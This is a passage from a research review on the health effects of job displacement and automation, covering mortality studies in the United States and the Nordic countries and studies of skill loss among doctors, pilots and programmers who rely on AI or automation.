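Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of 21,573 Pennsylvania men with national death records up to 2006. Each man had kept the same main employer, with at least 50 workers, from 1974 to 1979. The researchers counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce a year later was at least 30% below its earlier peak. About a third of the men met this definition. The researchers compared them with the rest, adjusting for differences in age and past earnings.

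In the year after the layoff, displaced men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. The gap then narrowed, but after 20 years their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher.

Such percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many men would have died anyway. In the comparison group, 3.67 men in every 1,000 died each year between 1987 and 1993. Applied to that rate, the increase in the first year is:

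3.67 × 0.5 to 3.67 × 1.0 = about 2 to 4 extra deaths per 1,000 men

By 2000 to 2006 the men were older, and 10.27 in every 1,000 of the comparison group died each year. The later increase is therefore:

10.27 × 0.10 to 10.27 × 0.15 = about 1 to 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 men a year

The long-run effect causes more deaths in total because it continues for decades. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that a layoff at 40 shortens a man's life by 1 to 1.5 years if the effect lasts for the rest of his life. Men who lost their jobs in their sixties had almost no long-run increase in mortality, perhaps because they could soon claim a pension and public health insurance.

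An employer choosing whom to lay off might pick workers who are often ill, and these men would have died sooner in any case. To check this, the researchers compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including the men who stayed, with everyone at stable firms. Whom the employer picked makes no difference to this comparison. The death rate was about 6.6% higher at the firms with layoffs. Because a mass layoff raised a man's chance of losing his job by about 30 percentage points, the effect per displaced man is:

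6.6% / 0.30 = 22%

This is close to the 17% average that Sullivan and von Wachter found by directly comparing displaced men with those who weren't displaced, so the selection of sicker workers for layoff probably doesn't explain the result. But the calculation assumes that layoffs didn't harm the men who stayed.

Lost income may explain much of the long-run increase in the death rate. Displaced men earned roughly 40% less than expected in the first year and still about 15% less after 11 years. Among all the men in the data, those who earned 10% less had a death rate about 5% higher. At that rate, a lasting earnings loss of 15% to 20% would correspond to a death rate 7.5% to 10% higher, more than half of the long-run increase. However, depression after a layoff could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life, so Sullivan and von Wachter do not claim that the lost income caused the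 deaths.

### Denmark, Sweden and Finland

The Danish evidence comes from complete closures, where the employer cannot choose whom to dismiss. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, followed 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. They gave more weight to men in the comparison group who resembled the displaced men in age, education, earnings, industry, past hospital stays and other characteristics. After weighting, the two groups had almost identical averages on all these characteristics.

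The death rate among displaced men was 84% higher in the year of the closure, at 3.6 per 1,000 instead of 2.0. Over four years, 137 of every 10,000 displaced men died, when 101 would have died without the closures. Over 20 years, the figures were 1,167 and 1,056. The gap therefore grew from 36 deaths per 10,000 men after four years to 111 after 20, whereas it would have shrunk if layoffs had only hastened the deaths of men who were about to die anyway.

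Eliason and Storrie's 2009 study of plant closures in Sweden found a similar effect at first. The risk of death was 44% higher in the first four years, according to *Mortality, Morbidity, and Occupational Decline* (Hernnäs, 2024). Browning and Heinesen report that the study found no effect among men after that, but it had far less data, so it could have missed an increase as small as the later Danish one.

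*Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* (Zellers, Azzi and colleagues, 2024) followed 590,823 Finnish workers through the severe recession of the early 1990s and up to 2020. Of these, 114,257 lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994 when their workplace closed or shed at least half its staff. At any given age, these workers died at a rate 9% higher than the comparison group (hazard ratio 1.09).

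| Study | People | First years | Longer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter | Long-serving men, Pennsylvania | 50% to 100% higher in the first year | 10% to 15% higher after 20 years |
| Browning and Heinesen | Men in steady full-time work, Denmark | 84% higher in the first year, 36% over four years | 17% higher over ten years, 10% over 20 |
| Eliason and Storrie | Men, Sweden | 44% higher over four years | No effect found after four years |
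| Zellers and colleagues | Men and women, Finland | 17% higher up to 2000 | 12% higher up to 2010, 9% up to 2020 |

### Why the estimates differ

The Finnish estimate looks small mainly because it is an average over as long as 30 years. The increase in Finland was 17% up to 2000, six to ten years after the job losses, which matches the Danish figure for ten years. It was 12% up to 2010, slightly more than the Danish figure for 20 years. The Finnish sample also includes women, whose risk rose less than men's.

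The American effect seems to be larger. The long-run Pennsylvania figure is a yearly rate 20 years later, whereas the Danish 10% covers the whole 20 years. In the last five of those years, the Danish men's death rate was only 7% higher. Browning and Heinesen put the American estimates at about twice their own.

Differences in welfare systems are a plausible reason why the results vary between places. Displaced Danes lost 13% of their earnings in the first year, about a third of the loss among displaced workers in Pennsylvania, and the Danish government paid for their hospital care. Americans often lose their health insurance when they lose their job. But four places are too few to separate the effect of welfare systems from the effects of other differences between them.

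Seniority is a weaker explanation. The Pennsylvania men had been with their employers for at least six years and some of the Danes for only one, but Browning and Heinesen found about the same effect when they looked only at men with three or more years in the job. Sullivan and von Wachter also found, after adjusting for age, that the effects were similar for men with at least three years of service and men with at least six.

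The local job market matters more. In Danish areas with unemployment above 9%, deaths over the first four years were 58% higher among displaced men, compared with 19% elsewhere. Pennsylvania was in a deep recession in the early 1980s, and nearly 30% of the displaced men had worked in steel, so Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their results may overstate the harm of a typical layoff. If AI eliminated many similar jobs in one place at once, conditions there might be closer to Pennsylvania's than to those in a Danish town with plenty of work.

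The Finnish results by year seem to support this. Workers who lost their jobs in 1990 or 1991, with the worst of the recession still ahead, had the largest increase in risk, and those who lost them in 1994 had none. But the people displaced in 1990 may simply have been less healthy to begin with. Only 19.5% of them had higher education, compared with 24.8% of the comparison group. By 1994 the shares were almost equal, at 29.8% and 29.0%. Zellers and colleagues adjusted for education in three broad levels, but not for earlier earnings or health.

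Zellers and colleagues also cite Finnish research in which people who kept their jobs at shrinking workplaces were no more likely to die. This finding supports the assumption behind Sullivan and von Wachter's check on selection. It also suggests that layoffs harm the health of people who lose their jobs much more than the health of colleagues who stay.

### What displaced workers die of

Of the 36 extra deaths per 10,000 Danish men in the first four years, 21 involved circulatory disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes. Alcohol-related disease and suicide accounted for about five each. The suicide rate was four times as high as expected in the year of the closure, but that figure is based on only 15 suicides. Cancer deaths did not clearly increase.

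Hospital records suggest that alcohol-related disease and mental illness last beyond the year of the closure. Admissions for alcohol-related disease were 70% higher than expected in that year and 23% higher over 20 years in total. Admissions for mental illness were 61% and 20% higher. These admissions were for serious conditions, such as alcoholic liver disease, and most people who drink too much or feel depressed are never hospitalized for it.

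Hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke hardly changed, even though more men died of them. Browning and Heinesen suggest that the stress of losing a job makes them more dangerous for men who would have had one anyway.

In Finland, deaths from lung cancer and from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, two illnesses that smoking commonly causes, were each 21% higher among displaced workers by 2020. These workers may have smoked more after losing their jobs, but they also had less schooling on average and may already have smoked more than others. The registers contain no information about smoking.

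### Robots and local death rates

To separate automation from other causes of layoffs, *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared death rates across American commuting zones between 1993 and 2007, when the number of industrial robots in the country rose fourfold. It used Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of robot exposure, which works like the shift-share instrument in Kouchekinia and colleagues' study but uses each industry's growth in robots instead of its growth in jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, to avoid counting robots that American firms bought because of local problems.

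Each additional robot per 1,000 workers raised annual deaths by about eight per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and four per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where one of the researchers works. Exposure rose by an average of 2.03 robots per 1,000 workers (O'Brien, 2023), which implies about 16 extra deaths a year per 100,000 men of that age. Drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, though the pattern varied with age and sex.

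An increase of eight deaths per 100,000 sounds small next to the figures for layoffs, but it is an average over all men, most of whom did not lose a job. Suppose that each robot cost ten people their jobs, so that one robot per 1,000 workers displaced 1,000 men in every 100,000. If all the extra deaths were among those men, the increase would be:

8 / 1,000 = 8 extra deaths per 1,000 displaced men a year

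That is at least twice the increase in the first year after a layoff in Pennsylvania, and it would be larger if each robot eliminated fewer jobs. As with Kouchekinia and colleagues' large estimate, the harm may have spread to people who kept their jobs, or health in the areas may already have been declining for other reasons.

The effect varied with public policy. Suicides and overdose deaths among middle-aged men rose less where unemployment benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, were more generous. Penn LDI reports that these deaths rose more in states with low minimum wages or laws that weaken unions. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien, adds that overdose deaths rose less in counties with more college graduates and stronger community ties. These comparisons can't establish that benefits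 saved lives, because generous states also differ from others in other ways, such as wealth and politics. Unexpectedly, overdose deaths rose more where doctors prescribed fewer opioids.

### Robots and disability claims

Disability claims seem to contradict the evidence on deaths. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method for a later period, 2004 to 2016. It found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced applications for federal disability insurance by about eight per 100,000 working-age residents. The drop was largest among people aged 55 to 64. Employment did not fall in the areas with more robots, and it rose among this older group.

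Venkataramani and colleagues had found the opposite for 2000 to 2007. Robots led more people to apply for disability insurance, and the average increase in exposure to robots could explain 12% of the national rise in applications. The number of people receiving benefits did not grow, because most of the additional applicants failed to qualify. This suggests that many applied because they had no work, not because they had become severely disabled.

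Both results can be correct if robots eliminated many jobs at first and few later. Altindag and colleagues found that employment fell in the early part of their data, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had reported, and then rose. People who still have a job have less reason to claim disability benefits, whatever their health.

Robots can also make work safer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's robot exposure lowered work injuries by about 1.2 cases a year per 100 workers. Altindag and colleagues cite similar findings from Italy and South Korea, but in Norway sick leave rose among manufacturing workers after their employers adopted robots. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* linked robots to poorer physical and mental health among manufacturing workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60, but found no clear effect on those in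 between. There is no obvious reason why the middle group would differ, so the age pattern may be chance.

Altindag and colleagues' result depends heavily on one industry. Carmakers and their suppliers installed 81% of new American robots in this period, so the comparison is largely between areas that make cars and areas that do not. The researchers found the same result after allowing for changes in local car employment. But 2004 to 2016 was an unusual time for American carmakers, and a pattern that depends on one industry could more easily be a coincidence than one found across many.

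This disagreement suggests that the health effects of automation, including AI, may depend on whether it eliminates jobs or changes them. A robot that lifts car doors can prevent back injuries, but software that drafts letters prevents few injuries of any kind.

### Shrinking occupations in Sweden

AI may shrink an occupation slowly, as employers stop replacing people who leave. Hernnäs studied this kind of decline using records of everyone at work in Sweden in 1985. She compared workers whose occupation later lost more than a quarter of its jobs with similar workers whose occupation did not. She counted deaths up to 2015, when the oldest workers were 65.

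Sweden changed its list of occupations in the 1990s and merged many that were disappearing, which made their decline hard to measure. Hernnäs therefore used the decline of the same occupations in the United States as an instrument for their decline in Sweden. Workers in occupations that shrank in the United States were 6% more likely to die during the period. Many of those occupations did not shrink in Sweden. After allowing for this, she estimated that a decline in Sweden itself raised deaths by 20%. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that an occupation's decline in the United States made its decline in Sweden about 30 percentage points more likely (6 / 20 = 0.30).

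Among men, deaths from cardiovascular disease were higher, though that estimate was imprecise. Among women, deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide were 38% higher in the simple comparison and 137% higher in the instrumental-variable estimate. Such deaths are rare before 65, so even the larger figure means few additional deaths. Still, most research on layoffs covers only men, and this result is a reason not to treat that gap as evidence that women are safe.

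Hernnäs reports that these workers earned, on average, only 2% to 5% less over 28 years than similar workers. The lowest-paid workers in each occupation lost about a tenth of their earnings and had the largest increase in deaths, which is consistent with lost income contributing to the deaths. But she cites a study in which Swedish lottery winners lived no longer than other people. Some of the harm may come from losing status or work that people were proud of, in which case replacing a displaced worker's income would not prevent all of it.

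### Why deaths can fall in a recession

Deaths usually fall during recessions, which is surprising if losing a job is so dangerous. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2024) compared American areas where unemployment rose by different amounts in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. They estimated that the recession lowered the yearly death rate by about 2.3%, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. Older people accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths avoided, and cleaner air seemed to be an important reason for the decline.

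This is compatible with the evidence on layoffs, because most people in a recession do not lose their jobs. Take an invented area with 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 die in a normal year. A recession displaces 2,000 people, and their death rate doubles from 4 to 8 per 1,000. Meanwhile, less traffic and industrial pollution lowers the death rate among everyone else by 2%:

Displaced workers: 2,000 × (8 − 4) / 1,000 = 8 more deaths

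Everyone else: 992 × 0.02 = about 20 fewer deaths

The area has 12 fewer deaths, even though the recession has doubled the risk of death for people who lost their jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter add that the typical worker loses little lifetime income in a recession and gains some free time, whereas a displaced worker loses a lot of income and usually has to work just as much in the next job. Much of the harm to displaced workers also comes years after the recession ends.

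In a recession, factories produce less, so they pollute less. Automation is unlikely to bring the same benefit, because a factory that replaces its workers with robots may produce as much as before, and an insurer that replaces its adjusters with AI never polluted much. This may partly explain why O'Brien and colleagues found that deaths rose in areas with more robots.

### Illness as a link to dementia

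The 2024 Lancet Commission, a group of specialists who review dementia research, lists depression, high blood pressure, excessive drinking and smoking among 14 risk factors for dementia that people or governments can change. Layoffs could therefore lead to dementia through illness, even if the loss of mental stimulation did no harm.

The evidence is fairly good for heavy drinking, because hospital admissions for drinking in Denmark stayed high for 20 years. It is mixed for depression. Admissions for mental illness also stayed high, but in Freise and colleagues' European study the rise in milder depression had disappeared by the next interview. A few months of low mood probably matter less for dementia than a long illness. Depression can also be an early symptom of dementia, which makes it look more like a cause than it is.

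None of these researchers measured blood pressure, so the evidence on it is indirect. A lasting rise in blood pressure should eventually cause more strokes, and a stroke can cause dementia. In Denmark, about as many men had died of or been hospitalized for a heart attack or stroke after ten years as would have without the closures, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than 7%. This counts against the idea that layoffs cause much dementia by damaging blood vessels, at least among men with free health care.

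The Danish figures also allow a rough estimate of the link through drinking and mental illness. Over 20 years, closures put an additional 61 men in every 10,000 in hospital for alcohol-related disease and 99 for mental illness, or 160 in total if no one had both. Suppose that 10% of men eventually develop dementia and that these illnesses double the risk:

160 × 0.10 = 16 additional cases per 10,000 displaced men

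Now suppose that ten times as many men had a milder illness that raised their risk by a fifth:

1,600 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 32 additional cases per 10,000

Together, these add 48 cases to the 1,000 that would have occurred anyway, an increase of about 5%. The assumptions are guesses, but they show why a serious effect on a minority may not change the average much. The increase could be larger in the United States, where layoffs seem to be more dangerous.

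Only the Finnish study looked at dementia directly, and only as a cause of death. Displaced workers were not significantly more likely to die of dementia or other nervous system disorders. Zellers and colleagues expected this and included these deaths as a check on their method, since a large difference would have suggested that the groups were not comparable. The result is weak evidence that layoffs do not cause dementia, because the oldest people in the study were only 85 in 2020 and most were much younger.

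### When the worst affected die first

If layoffs cause the deaths of some of the people whose cognition they harm most, later tests of the survivors will underestimate the harm. In Denmark, closures caused 111 extra deaths per 10,000 men over 20 years. Even if each of those men had lost one standard deviation (SD) of cognitive ability before he died, including them would change the average by only about 0.01 SD. Sullivan and von Wachter likewise judge that deaths were too few to make the surviving displaced men much healthier as a group.

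The bias from selective survival can be large in a small group that fares very badly. Suppose that 20 of 100 people who never work again lose 1 SD and the other 80 lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.2 SD. If ten of the 20 die before the next test and everyone else survives, ten of the remaining 90 have declined and the measured average loss is only 0.11 SD. Selective survival therefore can't explain why Freise and colleagues found so little effect among unemployed Europeans in general, but it could hide part of the harm to people with long illnesses or addictions.

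Studies of dementia are more vulnerable, because most cases occur at ages when many people have already died. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people who kept their jobs live to 80, compared with 570 of 1,000 displaced workers, and that 15% of the survivors in both groups have dementia. That makes 90 cases among those who kept their jobs and about 86 among the displaced. A researcher who divided the cases by the original 1,000 would conclude that layoffs protect against dementia. Comparing only survivors removes this error, but it can't show how many of those who died would have developed dementia had they lived.

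The same problem affects research that first examines people in old age, such as Edwin and colleagues' study of routine work in Norway. If people in routine jobs were more likely to die before 70, those who reached the clinic were unusually healthy for their group. The true difference in dementia risk between routine and varied work could then be larger than the study found.

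## Skill loss among people who use or supervise automated systems

AI also changes the work of people who keep their jobs. Many of them now check a machine's work instead of doing the task themselves, and they may become worse at it. If so, layoffs could harm others besides the people laid off, because fewer people would be able to notice when an automated system goes wrong.

People who rely on automation could suffer three different losses, which are easily confused. A doctor who stops reading scans unaided may become rusty. A trainee who has always had AI help may never learn to read them. Either might also, in principle, lose some general memory or reasoning ability, which would affect everything they do. Becoming rusty is the least serious, because people usually relearn a skill faster than a beginner learns it. Only a loss of general ability would count as faster cognitive aging, and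 the evidence for that loss is the weakest of the three.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. One measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and as part of a trial they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

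The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points. The margin of error for this drop ranges from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Critics point out that the patients differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Doctors found them in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain the result, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by:

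6.0 / (35.6 − 14.8) = 0.29, or 29 percentage points

A three-year change in median age is unlikely to explain such a large fall. More of the later patients were also men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional examinations may have replaced screening examinations, but if the days became busier, doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

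Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced. Perhaps their loss of skill lowered detection by more than the AI raised it. But something else, such as the mix of patients or the pace of work, may have lowered detection after the AI was introduced, whether or not doctors used it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, as it should have if doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the number did fall by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. It varies more between patients, which makes a fall of that size harder to confirm statistically. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but doctors found only about one per 16 examinations, so the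 margin of error allows for a fall of around half.

Doctors may also have redirected their attention instead of losing skill. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI might watch less closely for growths and take more care to inspect the whole bowel. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

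A Norwegian trial provides a better test of lasting skill loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
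|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who have AI help only some of the time may look less carefully on the days without it, then recover once it is gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, though it would still matter to patients. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes odds of detection 24% lower than before.

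There is little evidence of deskilling in other areas of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes staff who planned radiation treatment with an AI tool and seemed to get worse at planning and checking by hand. This conclusion is based on interviews and an informal exercise with a couple of people.

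### Airline pilots

In a 2014 study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

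Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to last, like riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks. Pilots may keep these skills by following the flight in their heads, even when they aren't touching the controls, but less able pilots might also be more easily distracted. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study provides only indirect evidence that their skills declined.

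A larger study suggests that manual skills fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

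The two results are compatible if manual flying becomes less precise but stays good enough. Casner and colleagues graded each pilot's performance, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations and studied about eight times as many pilots. The loss of thinking skills is the more worrying finding for AI use, because office work consists almost entirely of tasks like keeping track of a situation and working out what comes next.

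### Skills that people never learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were learning a new skill, rather than experienced workers, such as pilots or doctors, who could lose one they already had. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave both up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of the programmers had used. One group could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

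Anthropic, the AI company behind the experiment, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. (The gap given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, closer to 15 percentage points.) The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so the average programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. It scored lower at every level of programming experience, which suggests that experts also learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI does the work.

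The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. This is the most relevant result for oversight, because someone supervising AI-written code mainly needs to spot what is wrong with it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
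|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

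People who used the AI to understand the task scored about as well as those who had no AI. This is weak evidence that asking better questions prevents skill loss, because the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem well with larger experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments. Some participants solved problems with AI for about ten minutes and then lost it without warning, while others solved the same problems alone.

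In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, while the others solved 74%. This gap is inflated because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems. Weak participants in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying the answers, so more of them stayed in the sample. The second experiment selected people using a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for the others. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three experiments, but the difference was not significant in the second.

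In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Both groups had done the same exercises, so those who ignored the AI were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The differences in scores therefore probably reflect differences between the people as well as the effects of AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same pattern with logic puzzles, where people who requested help did worse once it was removed.

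Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. Their participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, and some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the AI. The experiments show that people practise less and try less hard after a few minutes of easy answers, but not that anyone forgot how to do fractions.

Liu and colleagues cite two other randomised experiments that suggest the loss can last. In a trial by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting fall in performance. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with the AI model GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version that guided students like a tutor did less harm.

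Studies of everyday AI use are larger but can't randomly assign people to use it. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI can answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Other changes in that period may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the lasting loss Barcaui found.

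*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them entered supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The results suggest that these contests admit people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. On the website, the two groups can produce identical work. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work would similarly struggle to tell which junior staff could later supervise the AI.

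### Does AI weaken general mental ability?

The best-known evidence for a wider loss comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the study, 54 people in three groups wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while sensors on the scalp recorded electrical activity in the brain. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity (how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked) and had trouble quoting their own essays.

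Everyone took part in three sessions over four months, and 18 people returned for a fourth in which they swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but some of their brain connectivity remained low. Kosmyna and colleagues call this lasting effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the original study needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found inconsistencies in its reporting. The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity may have affected brain activity. People who used a search engine could quote their essays just as well as people who used no tools, which doesn't fit the claim that cognitive harm increases with the amount of help.

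A more basic difficulty is that the study measured people's brain activity while they wrote and how well they remembered the essay, but not their general memory or reasoning. People who let ChatGPT write a sentence will naturally find it hard to quote, much as a taxi passenger may not remember the route, but their memory is no worse as a result.

Surveys can cover thinking in general, but they can't establish causes. *PAUSE* cites Gerlich's study of 666 people, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

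Evidence on older technology points the other way. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age at the start was 68.7. People who used digital technology, such as computers or the internet, had much lower odds of cognitive impairment (an odds ratio of 0.42). Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who don't use it are impaired, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. For users, the odds and the share impaired would be:

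0.25 × 0.42 = 0.105

0.105 / 1.105 = 9.5%

On these figures, impairment is about half as common among users. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower.

Reverse causation may explain much of this difference, since people whose memory is failing find new devices harder to use and may give them up. In a later summary, Benge and Scullin (2026) report that the result remained significant after they accounted for income, health, social support and cognitive reserve, but such checks can't remove the effect of early, undiagnosed decline.

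The result counts against the broad claim that digital devices damage older people's minds. It is less informative about AI. Learning to use a computer at 60 takes effort and lets people do things they could not do before, but a chatbot can remove effort from things they already do. To show that AI speeds up cognitive aging, researchers would need to follow users for years and find a faster decline on tests unrelated to the tasks they had handed over to AI. No known study has done this. The nearest evidence is the link between routine work and later impairment, which is uncertain and concerns whole careers.

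### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Concern about people supervising automated systems is much older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate processes in factories and aircraft because they regard people as unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are usually watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong.

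Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people gain by running it and recall less easily if they seldom need it. The person taking over must also know the current state of the process, and may need time to work this out if they have only been watching. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even motivated people can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

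More reliable automation makes skill loss worse. When a system fails only once in five years, its operator faces an unusual fault with almost no practice, whereas weekly failures would provide it regularly. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The research on pilots supports the part of her argument about fading skills, particularly for tasks that require thought. But it does not follow that automation makes the whole system less safe. Suppose that people working by hand make two serious errors in every 1,000 cases. A machine makes one, and its supervisors would catch 90% of its errors if they were in practice but catch only 60% because they are not. The number of errors that get through is:

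1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4 per 1,000 cases

That is four times as many as with practised supervisors, but still far fewer than the two per 1,000 made by hand. If the machine instead makes ten errors per 1,000 cases, unpractised supervisors miss four, which is twice the number made by hand. Practised supervisors would miss only one. Human skill therefore matters most when a system is good enough for people to stop practising but still makes many mistakes.

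Bainbridge's argument also depends on how an organisation shares out the difficult cases. Every airliner needs its own pilots, so each pilot rarely faces an emergency, but an insurer can give its difficult claims to fewer adjusters. Suppose 100 adjusters each handle 1,000 claims a year, 50 of them difficult, and an AI takes over all the easy ones. If everyone stays, each adjuster still sees 50 difficult claims a year. If the insurer keeps only five adjusters, each sees 1,000 difficult claims a year and gets far more practice at them than before.

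If an AI handles the easy insurance claims and leaves the difficult ones to the adjusters who remain after layoffs, those adjusters' skills could improve, as long as the AI reliably identifies which claims are difficult. If it doesn't, the adjusters have to search for mistakes among thousands of claims that look easy, a monotonous task that people do badly. Automating the easy claims also removes the work on which new adjusters learned the job.

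### Age and the ability to monitor

Someone supervising an automated system has to stay attentive, remember what the system was doing a minute ago, notice a change, work out its cause and act in time. Most of this depends on fluid ability, but knowing what normal operation looks like is a crystallized ability, which lasts better with age. An older supervisor may therefore recognize a familiar fault immediately but take longer to understand a new one.

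The United States makes most air traffic controllers retire at 56, partly out of concern about slower thinking. In a 2009 study, Nunes and Kramer tested whether experience makes up for age by comparing younger and older controllers with people of similar ages who had never done the job. Experience protected older controllers in only a few respects on basic tests of mental ability, but it helped them much more on simulated air traffic tasks, especially the most complex ones.

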